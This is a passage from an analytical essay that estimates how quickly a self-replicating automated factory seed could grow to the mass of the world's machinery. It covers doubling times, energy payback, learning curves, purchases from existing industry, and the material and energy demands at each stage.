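The input-output rate describes an economy whose industries are already large. Binder calls it conservative partly because it leaves out the efficiencies of larger-scale production. That is fair for an economy starting at America's size, but the rate overstates how fast a 100-tonne seed could grow, because the seed would begin without efficiencies that present industry already has. Dividing 100 tonnes of plant evenly among 398 industries would give each about 250 kg.

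A rule of thumb in chemical engineering is that a plant's cost rises with roughly the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a plant with a thousandth of the capacity costs about 16 times as much per tonne of output. If all of a seed's equipment followed this rule, a doubling time of one year would become about 16 years. That is probably too pessimistic, because a seed would use different and far fewer processes, but it does show how badly a shrunken copy of American industry would perform.

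Designs made for small scale are a better guide. Estimates for NASA's lunar factory put its equipment at 63 to 146 tonnes for an output of 100 tonnes per working year, which gives a copy time of 0.6 to 1.5 working years. Each working year takes two calendar years, so the copy time is between 15 months and three years.

Lackner and Wendt's desert colony, which gets daylight every day, is supposed to be quicker. Bass gives a doubling time of six months and says a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. But doubling every six months for ten years would expand a football field to only about 5,000 square kilometres, less than the state of Delaware. Covering North America in that time would take about 32 doublings, one every three and a half to four months. Freitas and Merkle give the colony's replication time as 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about four and a half months.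 The times for both designs are only as reliable as the estimates of what each machine could do.

### Months: known methods and smaller machines

American companies chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive, so those methods are a poor fit for an economy with cheap robots. In the third part of his series, Binder considers an economy that instead uses current or past methods chosen for cheap robot labour. His central estimate is that it could double in four to eight months.

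Part of the gain comes from removing whatever exists only because people work there, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Together with building at the fastest speeds yet achieved and not waiting for permits, this brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Binder trusts this change most.

Lighter, simpler equipment with a shorter life could also speed up doubling. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. The extra steel that makes the machine last that long would do more good now in a second machine. Binder took his figures for how far each kind of equipment could be simplified from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They are engineering judgements, not based on test data.

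Older production methods also become attractive again. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital per tonne of product, and the maximum self-reproduction rate has more than halved as a result. Binder compared 97 goods across five sets of tables from 1947 to 2017 and used an optimisation program to pick the cheapest method for each. With the other changes added, the doubling time falls to between four and a half and five months. The comparison is most reliable for goods such as aluminium or electricity, which have changed little since 1947, and least reliable for machinery. Consumption would lengthen all these times, as in the first part.

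Construction lag limits how far better methods can shorten the doubling time. Suppose a machine makes its own mass in a year, nothing wears out, and each new machine takes six months to start work. The system doubles in about 12 months, compared with eight without the lag. If the machines became ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to about three months, compared with 25 days without the lag.

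Shrinking the machines might save more time than improving the methods. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman describes an "Autofac", a metal shed a metre across that weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and automated machine tools. He scaled it down from a 6,250 kg machine shop by a factor of five in each direction. Because smaller tools finish each part sooner, shrinking alone would cut a doubling time of one year to about ten weeks. Feynman estimates that running day and night and building cheaper machines would cut it further, to about five weeks.

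That doubling time is for a machine shop, which cuts metal smelted elsewhere. Feynman acknowledges that ovens, electric motors and processes that depend on heat spreading through a material don't speed up in this way, and a complete seed factory needs all of them. The result would also be many tiny machines. He proposes keeping most of them at the fastest size and using a small fraction to build larger ones, which works only if small machines can make every part of large ones.

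One reader of Feynman's post replied that automated control mattered more than size. Machine shops still need people to change cutting inserts and clear away tangled metal shavings, and a robot that could do this would make ordinary shops grow quickly too.

### Weeks: how fast a power supply could copy itself

Every physical process needs energy, and so does building the equipment that supplies it. The energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as was spent building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, the panels can't grow faster than one-tenth a day. The limit is therefore:

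shortest doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time

For the ten-day panel, the lower limit on doubling time is about seven days. Today's solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, so their limit is just over eight months. In an economy that runs entirely on such farms, the power sector takes longest to reproduce itself. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the sector's payback time at 1.6 years when the tables include all its suppliers, and the whole economy's doubling time at 17 months.

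Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder therefore sketches a panel that lasts only one year. It is a plastic film with two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, sealed inside. Machines unroll the film over the ground and staple it down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and averages 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

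The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the film. If power has to travel 1,000 km and iron-air batteries store enough for the night, the energy payback time rises to about ten days, mostly because of the aluminium cables, steel towers, power converters and batteries.

Factories add to this, because they too take energy to build. In a slowly growing economy, a smelter spreads that energy over decades of output. In one that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only days old and have made very little. For the 1,000 km system, Binder finds:

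payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

The 154 is the sum of contributions from each step of production. Aluminium smelting, for example, accounts for three days of the 10.4, and a smelting cell must run for 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. Multiplying the two gives nearly a third of the 154. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, which gives a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days. The time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

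Binder repeats this calculation for panels next to the factories and 1,000 km away, with and without storage. The shortest doubling time in each case stays between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain loses up to twelve days to transport and waiting.

This limit applies only to the energy sector. The design is also unproven. No manufacturer makes perovskite panels of this kind at scale, and one battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires it to last a year. The doubling time does not depend much on any one part, though, because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many materials. Even if the whole system took three times as much energy to build as Binder estimates, the doubling time would still be weeks.

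Binder suggests that vehicles, robots and chips might double more slowly than energy, because they have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. An advanced chip now spends about 90 days in production. In a system that doubles every 16 days, 90 days is 5.6 doublings, so foundries would start about 50 chips for every one they finished. Foundries would therefore need a much larger share of the system's equipment than they have today, as would any other process that takes months. A doubling time of weeks is credible for a power supply built by simple machines, but not yet for a complete industry.

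### Days or less: flies, algae and nanotechnology

Living things can reproduce much faster than industry doubles. Forethought considers the fastest-reproducing animals with brains, because bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, doubling about every 1.2 days. Rat populations double in about six weeks under good conditions. Forethought therefore takes days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double.

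But flies and rats eat food that plants and microbes have already made, so their doubling times leave out most of the supply chain, as a robot's would if it bought all its parts. Cyanobacteria and microalgae are a fairer comparison because they grow from air, water, minerals and light. According to the fourth part of Binder's series, the fastest of them double every couple of hours. This shows that fast copying is possible, but not that a factory could do it, because these organisms can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy over long distances.

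Freitas and Merkle plot copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals. They fit the line:

copying time in seconds = 1.78 × 10^7 × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)

The formula gives a doubling time of just under an hour for a bacterium of 10^-15 kg and seven months for a one-kilogram animal. The paper describes NASA's factory, the desert colony and a proposed interstellar probe as close to the line, but the chart spans nearly 20 powers of ten, so a point that looks close can still be off by a large factor. For 100 tonnes the formula gives ten years, while the NASA team assumed one.

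The data also mix different measures. For mammals and birds, Freitas and Merkle use the length of gestation or incubation, although a newborn can't reproduce yet. For trees they use the time to first flowering, and for bacteria the time between cell divisions. Larger organisms do tend to take longer, but the line can't predict the doubling time of a particular machine.

A LEGO robot in the same data copies itself unusually fast for its mass, because people had already made the bricks. Hall (1999), in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, gives a simple formula:

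copying time = operations needed to build one copy ÷ (working units × operations each performs per second)

Adding a second working unit doubles the speed of assembly. If it also doubles the number of operations needed to build a copy, the copying time stays the same.

The fastest proposals rely on nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products from molecules. Freitas and Merkle expect such machines to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. They say a millionfold expansion, which is about twenty doublings, would then take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. But twenty doublings at that rate take only 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, so one of their figures must be wrong by a factor of ten. They also describe their own assembler design, which would be at least a thousand times slower than an organism of the same size.

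In one design, tiny machines make tiny parts, larger machines join those into bigger parts, and so on up to the finished product. Large systems of this kind would copy themselves more slowly than small ones. Freitas and Merkle explain that each added stage, twice the size of the one before, makes the whole system eight times heavier but its output only four times larger. The system therefore needs twice as long to make its own mass, so copying time grows with the cube root of mass. If a one-kilogram system could copy itself in an hour, a 100-tonne system would take about two days. Many small systems working side by side would keep the faster pace, but they could make only small products.

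Sunlight imposes a stricter limit. In 1,000 seconds, a square metre of Binder's film delivers about 40 kilojoules. Making the film takes about 41 MJ per kilogram, so this is enough for about one gram of new material. A solar-powered system that doubled every 17 minutes would therefore have to weigh about a gram per square metre or less, including all its machinery. Anything heavier would need another energy source, such as fuel. For nanotechnology as a whole, Binder concludes that doubling would still take weeks if the system had to store energy overnight and send it across a country, though he cannot rule out several days if it did everything locally.

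## How long would the whole growth take?

An automated industry using present methods would probably double every one to two years. At that pace, a seed factory of 1 to 100 tonnes would take 26 to 64 years to match the mass of the world's 5 Gt of machinery. At one week per doubling, it would take six to seven and a half months. Each time in the table is the number of doublings multiplied by a constant doubling time.

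| Doubling time | Machinery, 100-tonne seed | Machinery, 1-tonne seed | Everything built, 100-tonne seed | Everything built, 1-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 26 days | 32 days | 33 days | 40 days |
| One week | 5.9 months | 7.4 months | 7.7 months | 9.2 months |
| One month | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Six months | 13 years | 16 years | 17 years | 20 years |
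| One year | 26 years | 32 years | 33 years | 40 years |
| Two years | 51 years | 64 years | 67 years | 80 years |

The longest time in any row is about 1.6 times the shortest, while the times in any column differ more than 700-fold. No industry has ever doubled its machinery in a day or a week, but the times in even the bottom three rows differ by a factor of four.

If the doubling time is two years instead of one, a 100-tonne seed takes 51 years instead of 26 to reach the target mass. An error in the target mass would cause the same delay only if the true figure were 50 million times larger, in which case the world's machinery would weigh nearly a fifth as much as the oceans.

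The table treats the target as fixed, although the world keeps buying machines. If the seed doubles every d years and the target every D years, the seed catches up after:

total time = doubling count ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

The metal footprint of the world's machinery doubled about every 17 years after 2000. If that continued, a 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would need 27 years instead of 26, and one that doubled every two years would need 58 instead of 51. If the seed doubled every month, the time needed would hardly change.

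### How learning could shorten the doubling time

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it, so a constant doubling time may be too cautious. According to *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), Theodore Wright first noted the pattern in 1936, in the production of aeroplanes. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which adapts his rule to fusion plants, uses it in this form:

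unit cost = first-unit cost × (units made so far)^b

The exponent b is negative. The learning rate is the share by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, or 1 − 2^b. If b is −0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent, so a machine that costs $100 at first costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

If machines become twice as easy to make, the same machines can make twice as many a year, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. Forethought found no trustworthy data on how fast robots get cheaper, so it collected estimates for other sectors.

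| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gives no raw data | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

Four of the ranges come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). That study tested six cost-forecasting rules on 62 technologies, and Wright's rule gave the best forecasts. Forethought concludes from the whole table that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates from 50 down to 13 per cent.

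In a worked example, a one-tonne seed starts with a doubling time of one year, which halves after every three doublings until it reaches two weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* supports a limit of about two weeks, but only for a power supply and the factories that build it.

| Doublings | Doubling time | Time taken | Mass at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 years | 8 tonnes |
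| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 18 months | 64 tonnes |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 9 months | 512 tonnes |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 4.5 months | 4,100 tonnes |
| 13 to 15 | 3.3 weeks | 10 weeks | 33,000 tonnes |
| 16 to 32.2 | 2 weeks | 8 months | 5 Gt |

The total is about 6.5 years, compared with 32 at a constant one-year doubling time. Nearly half of it goes on growing from one tonne to eight. If the doubling time could keep halving without limit, the times would form the series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, which never exceeds six years however heavy the target is. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives a wide range:

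| Change to the example | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 years |
| The seed weighs 100 tonnes | 6.2 years |
| The doubling time halves after every doubling | 3.0 years |
| It halves after every five doublings | 10 years |
| It halves after every ten doublings | 18 years |
| It starts at two years | 12 years |
| It never falls below four months | 13 years |
| New machines always wait six months before starting work | about 13 years |

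The seed's mass now has very little effect on the total time, because the extra doublings a smaller seed needs come at the end of the schedule, when each takes two weeks. The starting doubling time still has a large effect.

The four-month row uses the fast end of the estimates in Binder's series for current or past production methods. In the last row, the machines improve as in the main example, but the wait limits the benefit. As *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shows, once the wait is as long as the doubling time, more productive machines raise the growth rate only logarithmically. The final doublings in that row still take almost eleven weeks each.

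Forethought extrapolates learning even further. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when it made the estimate. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times as many. By then, a one-year doubling time would have fallen to a few days on Forethought's conservative assumption, a few hours on the median one, and less than a second on the aggressive one. No machine shop could copy itself in less than a second, so a learning curve fitted to a few doublings can't hold for thirty. Forethought uses the calculation only to argue that doubling times of days or weeks might be reachable before the Earth runs out of room for robots. It also warns that factories or infrastructure could improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

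### Would a small seed learn that quickly?

The worked example treats each doubling of the seed as a doubling of experience. That is wrong for ordinary machinery, because the world's experience already includes making the 5 Gt of machines now in use and all those since scrapped. When a one-tonne seed makes its second tonne, it adds less than one part in five billion to the total mass made.

If the world's cumulative output so far is 5 Gt, a seed that grows to 5 Gt doubles that total only once, at the very end. If costs halve with every three doublings of the total, the seed's doubling time stays within a week of one year for the first 28 doublings and falls to about nine and a half months by the end. Learning therefore saves only about four months out of 32 years.

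A seed could speed up much earlier if its design had a learning curve of its own. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), which models the cost of cars, points out that learning happens in components such as engines and batteries, which several technologies may share. A seed made of standard motors, bearings and lathes would therefore start with parts that have already been improved for a century and have little room left to improve. One with printed motors and vacuum-tube computers would have a lot of room to improve, but would start with worse machines. In either case, fitting everything together into a factory that copies itself would be new, and its builders would probably find many ways to improve it.

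Production before the launch also counts as experience. If the builders had already made 100 tonnes of prototypes, a one-tonne seed would have to grow to 700 tonnes before its experience had doubled three times, and the total growth time would rise from 6.5 years to about 13. Experience speeds up copying only if someone, or some AI system, measures what goes wrong and revises the design. If each factory follows the original instructions exactly, the hundredth copy takes as long as the first.

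Learning curves are least reliable at the beginning, which takes up most of the accelerated schedule. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that the curve holds only for technologies already on the market, and that costs may rise before a technology reaches the market. A first seed factory would be in that pre-market stage.

It is also unclear how much of the historical fall in costs came from production. Research lowers costs too, and a model that includes only production attributes the whole fall to it. Historical data rarely separate the two effects. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that production of most technologies has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so a rule based on cumulative output and a rule based on the passage of time give similar forecasts. For a factory that doubles every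 year, the two rules would give very different forecasts.

The Second World War is a better test because governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used a large collection of American wartime data and found that production experience and outside technical progress lowered costs by roughly similar amounts. If costs halve after three doublings and only half of that effect comes from experience, halving costs through experience alone would take six doublings. The worked example would then take nearly 12 years.

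According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), the economist William Nordhaus took a similar view in 2014. He argued that estimates of learning are too high when they ignore outside innovation, and that realistic exponents lie between 0 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, costs take two doublings to halve, so the fast end of Forethought's range, one doubling, is probably too optimistic if experience is the only cause.

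### Research that doesn't wait for tonnage

Research could speed up a small seed's growth from the start, because research doesn't depend on how much the seed has already made. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In its note on the industrial explosion, Forethought guesses that robot technology already doubles in efficiency every one to four years.

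If the whole factory improved at that rate, a seed that initially took one year to double would see its growth rate double every one to four years. If the growth rate doubled every two years, a one-tonne seed would match the mass of the world's machinery after 7.2 years. Across the full range of Forethought's guess, this would take about 4.5 to 11 years. Unlike learning from production, this route would speed up growth even if the seed never became a noticeable part of world industry.

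A growth rate that doubled every two years would also give the builders little reason to hurry. Launching the seed a year later would delay the finish by only about five weeks, provided that research continued during that year and the seed started with the improved design.

Physical experiments could slow this route down. Forethought itself expects that some kinds of technological progress might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments. A full test of whether a seed can copy itself takes at least one copy time. If that is a year, researchers can run many tests side by side but still get only one generation of results a year. Simulations and tests of single machines would be faster, so research would probably help some parts of the factory long before others.

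### Buying machines from existing industry

So far the seed has grown only from its own output. On Earth, its owners could also buy machines from ordinary suppliers and add them to the system. If the system weighs m tonnes at the start, grows at a rate g and receives s tonnes of useful machinery a year, then:

mass after t years = (m + s/g) × e^(g × t) − s/g

where g = ln 2 ÷ doubling time

Once the system is large, the last term is negligible, and the system grows as if it had started with a seed of m + s/g tonnes and bought nothing.

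At a one-year doubling time, g is 0.693, so s/g is about 1.44 years' worth of purchases. Buying 10,000 tonnes a year therefore has the same effect as starting with 14,400 tonnes, and a one-tonne seed needs about 18 doublings instead of 32.

| Purchases per year | Equivalent seed | Doublings to reach 5 Gt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 tonne | 32.2 |
| 100 tonnes | 145 tonnes | 25.0 |
| 10,000 tonnes | 14,400 tonnes | 18.4 |
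| 1 million tonnes | 1.4 million tonnes | 11.8 |

Ten thousand tonnes a year is modest. The world puts about 0.4 Gt of metal into new machinery each year, 40,000 times as much. At an assumed price of $20,000 a tonne, the purchases would cost $200 million a year, which a single large company could afford. A million tonnes a year would cost $20 billion.

The owners wouldn't have to keep buying for long. A tonne bought after one year has one fewer doubling ahead of it than a tonne bought at the start, so it adds half as much to the final mass. The first year's purchases provide half of the total benefit, and the first three years' provide seven-eighths. Stopping after three years would delay the finish by only about ten weeks. By the end of the first year, the system would be producing mass as fast as the owners were buying it.

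Purchases save more time when the system grows slowly. With a two-year doubling time, buying 10,000 tonnes a year is equivalent to starting with a seed of 29,000 tonnes and cuts the total growth time from 64 years to 35. With a one-month doubling time, it is equivalent to a seed of only 1,200 tonnes and cuts the total from 2.7 years to 1.8.

The formula assumes that the purchases include the right mixture of machines. Ten thousand tonnes of bulldozers would not be a seed. Buying machines helps the system get through the slow early doublings, but it doesn't remove the need for closure, because the system would still have to import any parts it can't make.

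### Starting from a whole economy

A country could divert much more of its output than a company can. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* begins with a simple model of this, which is the purchase formula in terms of money. Investors put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If f is the share of GDP invested and v is the value of capital needed per unit of yearly output:

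time to double output = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v/f)

The model uses 13 per cent of GDP as a rough upper limit, because that is about what Americans invest in structures, equipment and housing. At that share, output doubles in about five years. If investors divert only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds about seven years, for the same reason that a much smaller seed adds only a few doublings.

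With capital worth three times yearly output and a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the formula gives 4.5 years if investment is 13 per cent of GDP and 12.5 years if it is 0.1 per cent. The weakness of this model is that it assumes money can buy whatever machines are needed. Investors can spend 13 per cent of GDP on machine tools only if manufacturers can make that many.

The full model therefore tracks 71 sectors of the American economy. An imaginary planner chooses how much capacity to add in each sector, but no sector can produce more than its installed capital allows. Consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. Over a long enough period, the best strategy is almost the same whatever the planner finally wants to produce. The economy should first shift to the mix of industries that grows fastest, and switch to the desired goods only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike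 theorem, because a driver on a long journey can save time by detouring to the motorway.

Today's economy is far from that mix. Machinery and metals start small, so their output can double within months. Energy is slowest, because it is already a large part of the economy and new power stations need a lot of capital. Every industry needs energy, so the model uses utilities' output as its best single measure of the economy's size. Without construction lags, it grows as follows:

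| | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's shifts | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers, today's shifts | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with wartime shifts | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The later doublings are much faster than the first, because by then the economy has mostly finished changing its mix of industries. Realistic construction lags raise the 2.4 years for wartime shifts to about four. If people also consume part of the growing output, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years in the most plausible cases. With half of output reinvested and a half-year lag, for example, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, then again in 2.3. With 30 per cent reinvested and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent doesn't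 help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

Converting old factories and offices would save a few months at most, even if the planner could recover all their value. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. The economy's existing capacity to make machines helps far more than its buildings do.

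The timetable leaves out some delays. It assumes that automation works everywhere from the first day and that investors respond at once, and early construction may be slower than later construction. But growth could also start faster than the timetable assumes, because the economy will probably have shifted towards robots and capital goods by the time AI can automate everything. In his August 2026 essay, Binder keeps the estimate of about four years for the first doubling of electricity output and two for the next. He expects a boom in which prices of physical goods rise, idle factories restart and more people may work in factories for a while.

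Chip production could delay the growth. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that a very complex industry with long lead times might not scale up however much money investors spent, and that the limit might appear only around the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could make up for long lead times by starting more production. He also acknowledged that he had not investigated this in detail. The model can't settle the question because it has only 71 sectors, and Binder acknowledged that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger ones.

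Americans own a little under 2 tonnes of machinery each by the measure Hertwich and colleagues use, or about 0.65 Gt in all. An economy of that size would need about three doublings to reach 5 Gt. If its machinery grew as fast as its energy output, that would take 7.7 years with today's shifts or 4.9 with wartime shifts, not counting construction lags. A half-year lag would add about two years to the wartime figure by the time energy output had quadrupled. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would grow to about 21,000 tonnes in 7.7 years.

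## What would the system weigh and consume at each stage?

After 15 doublings, a one-tonne seed weighs about 33,000 tonnes. That is nearly half of the 32.2 doublings it needs to match the mass of the world's machinery, but it still weighs only a third as much as a large aircraft carrier. The last column of the table gives the power needed to make the next year's steel if the system were all steel and doubled once a year.

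| Doublings | Mass | Roughly as heavy as | Power for yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 tonne | A small car | 0.5 kW |
| 5 | 32 tonnes | A loaded lorry | 15 kW |
| 10 | 1,000 tonnes | Five aluminium-smelting cells with their foundations | 470 kW |
| 15 | 33,000 tonnes | A third of a large aircraft carrier | 15 MW |
| 20 | 1 million tonnes | Ten large aircraft carriers | 480 MW |
| 25 | 34 million tonnes | Brazil's steel output in 2025 | 15 GW |
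| 30 | 1.1 Gt | A little more than China's steel output in 2025 | 490 GW |
| 32.2 | 5 Gt | The world's machinery in 2016 | 2.3 TW |
| 35 | 34 Gt | A low estimate of the world's industrial plant | – |
| 40 | 1,100 Gt | Everything people had built by 2016 | – |

The steel outputs come from *World Steel in Figures 2026*, the yearly handbook of the World Steel Association (worldsteel). The power column uses the handbook's 2024 figure for the energy used to make a tonne of crude steel, 20.95 gigajoules (GJ). The column stops at 5 Gt because the two heaviest targets are mostly concrete and gravel. Binder sketched the smelting cell for a fast-growing power industry. It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. It weighs about 200 tonnes, so a one-tonne seed would need almost eight doublings to weigh as much as one cell. A 100-tonne seed would start 6.6 doublings down the table.

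At a constant doubling time, the mass at the halfway point is:

halfway mass = √(seed mass × target mass)

With a constant doubling time and a target of 5 Gt, a system grown from a one-tonne seed would weigh about 70,000 tonnes halfway through the growth period, and one grown from a 100-tonne seed about 700,000 tonnes. After nine-tenths of the time, the system grown from the one-tonne seed would have reached only 11 per cent of the target, because the last doubling adds 2.5 Gt.

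Through the first half of its doublings, the system would weigh no more than about 70,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks make every 20 minutes, so it would be too small to show up in world statistics. Its power use could still be detected, because a 70,000-tonne plant that doubled every week would draw about 1.7 GW just to make its steel, as much as a large power station supplies.

### Material added each year

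The mass that a steadily doubling system adds is proportional to the mass it already has:

mass added per year = ln 2 × mass ÷ doubling time in years

A 5 Gt system with a one-year doubling time adds mass at a rate of 0.693 × 5, or about 3.5 Gt a year. This rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Mass added per year at 5 Gt | Compared with world steel output | Compared with all extraction |
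|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.5 Gt | 1.9 times | 3% |
| One month | 42 Gt | 22 times | 39% |
| One week | 180 Gt | 98 times | 1.7 times |
| One day | 1,270 Gt | 680 times | 12 times |

These rates apply at the moment the system reaches 5 Gt, and a fast system would not keep them up for a year. One that doubled weekly would add 2.5 Gt in its final week, as much as the world's steelworks produce in 16 months.

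Steelmakers produced 1.85 Gt in 2025. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) estimates, partly by modelling, that people mined, quarried, pumped, harvested and felled 106.6 Gt of material in 2024. That total has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since 1970. At that rate, it would take about 14 years to grow by the extra 42 Gt needed for monthly doubling.

Much of the 106.6 Gt is of no use for building machines. Circle Economy's *The Circularity Gap Report 2025* (2025) puts biomass at about 24 per cent of the materials entering the economy and fossil fuels burned for energy at 13 per cent. Without those, the total is closer to 65 Gt, and the 42 Gt is nearly two-thirds of it.

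The system would also have to mine more material than it adds to its own mass. In 2024, mines produced 2.6 Gt of iron ore, and furnaces turned it into about 1.4 Gt of iron, or 1.8 tonnes of ore per tonne of iron. Steelmakers save ore by melting scrap, but a fast-growing system would have hardly any scrap to melt. If its machines last 15 years and it doubles every year, the machines it scraps weigh one 33,000th as much as those it builds. A system made of steel and doubling every year would need 6.3 Gt of ore a year when its mass reached 5 Gt, about 2.4 times what the world mined in 2024.

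If a tenth of the machinery wore out each year, replacing it would add 14 per cent to demand for a system that doubles yearly, but only about 1 per cent for one that doubles monthly.

### When buying from others stops being enough

While the system is small, its owners could buy metal and parts from ordinary suppliers. The 0.7 Gt of metal that went into all new machinery in 2019 is a rough upper limit on what they could buy in a year. The system would need all of that metal once it was large enough to add 0.7 Gt to its mass each year.

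| Doubling time | Mass when it needs all 0.7 Gt a year | Doublings still to go | Doublings to go if it can buy only a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 Gt | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| One month | 84 million tonnes | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| One week | 19 million tonnes | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| One day | 3 million tonnes | 10.8 | 14.1 |

Beyond that point the system must supply its own materials. The last column is more realistic, since existing customers would not give up all their machinery, and even a tenth is a large share for one buyer. Buying the world's entire steel output, rather than just the metal in machinery, would delay the limit by only 1.4 doublings.

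A faster system therefore has to produce its own metal at a smaller size, which is difficult because mines and smelters are among the hardest plants to build small. A system that doubled weekly and bought a tenth of the machinery metal would have to start doing so once it weighed about 2 million tonnes, roughly as much as twenty aircraft carriers.

The system would also have to shift towards the fastest-growing mix of industries. Binder's version of that mix for the United States, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, raises primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. These shares use today's prices, which would change with the economy, but they suggest how much smelting and building a system would have to do once it stopped buying metal. If owners waited until the market ran short, the rest of the system would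 stand partly idle while they built that capacity, so they would do better to start their own mines several doublings earlier.

### Energy

Making 5 Gt of crude steel at 20.95 GJ a tonne takes about 105 exajoules (EJ). The world's energy supply passed 600 EJ in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), so making the whole target mass would take about two months' worth of that supply. A slow system could spread this energy use over decades, but a fast one would need most of the energy in the last few doublings.

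| Doubling time | Energy per year at 5 Gt | Compared with world supply | Average power | Land under solar film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 73 EJ | 12% | 2.3 TW | 58,000 km², about the size of Croatia |
| One month | 870 EJ | 1.5 times | 28 TW | 690,000 km², about the size of Texas |
| One week | 3,800 EJ | 6 times | 120 TW | 3 million km², a little less than India |
| One day | 26,500 EJ | 44 times | 840 TW | 21 million km², a seventh of all land |

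The land areas assume Binder's thin solar film, which averages 40 watts per square metre over day and night, and leave out storage losses.

All these energy figures are low. The worldsteel average includes steel from scrap, which takes less energy than steel from ore, and it leaves out the energy needed to turn crude steel into machines. Replacing a tenth of the steel with aluminium, at Binder's figure of 76 GJ a tonne, would raise the total by a quarter.

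The real energy use per tonne could be much higher, judging by NASA's lunar factory design. Running at its nominal 1.7 MW for a working year to make 100 tonnes, the factory would use about 540 GJ a tonne, 26 times the figure for steel. It would get its materials by melting and dissolving ordinary soil, while steelworks start from rich ore. At that rate, a system that doubled yearly would use three times the world's energy supply by the time it weighed 5 Gt. Even at the NASA team's lowest power estimate, 0.47 MW, it would use most of today's supply. The energy per tonne is therefore much less certain than the tonnage.

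The energy needed per tonne also decides whether metal or energy runs short first. A tenth of the world's energy would make 2.9 Gt of crude steel a year, four times the metal that goes into new machinery. If the system took as much energy per tonne as crude steel, it would need all of that machinery metal two doublings before it needed a tenth of world energy. With NASA's 540 GJ a tonne and yearly doubling, it would reach that share of energy at a mass of only 0.16 Gt, five doublings before the end.

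The power supply adds to the system's weight. Binder's solar power design, with batteries for the night and 1,000 km transmission lines, needs about 27 kg of iron per kilowatt delivered. The 120 TW for weekly doubling would take 3.3 Gt of iron, two-thirds of the system's 5 Gt mass. The 840 TW for daily doubling would take 23 Gt, which is impossible because it exceeds the mass of the whole system. Running the factories only by day, right beside the panels, would save most of this iron, but they would be idle at night. These results agree with the doubling time of about two weeks that Binder derived from the energy payback time.

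### Ore

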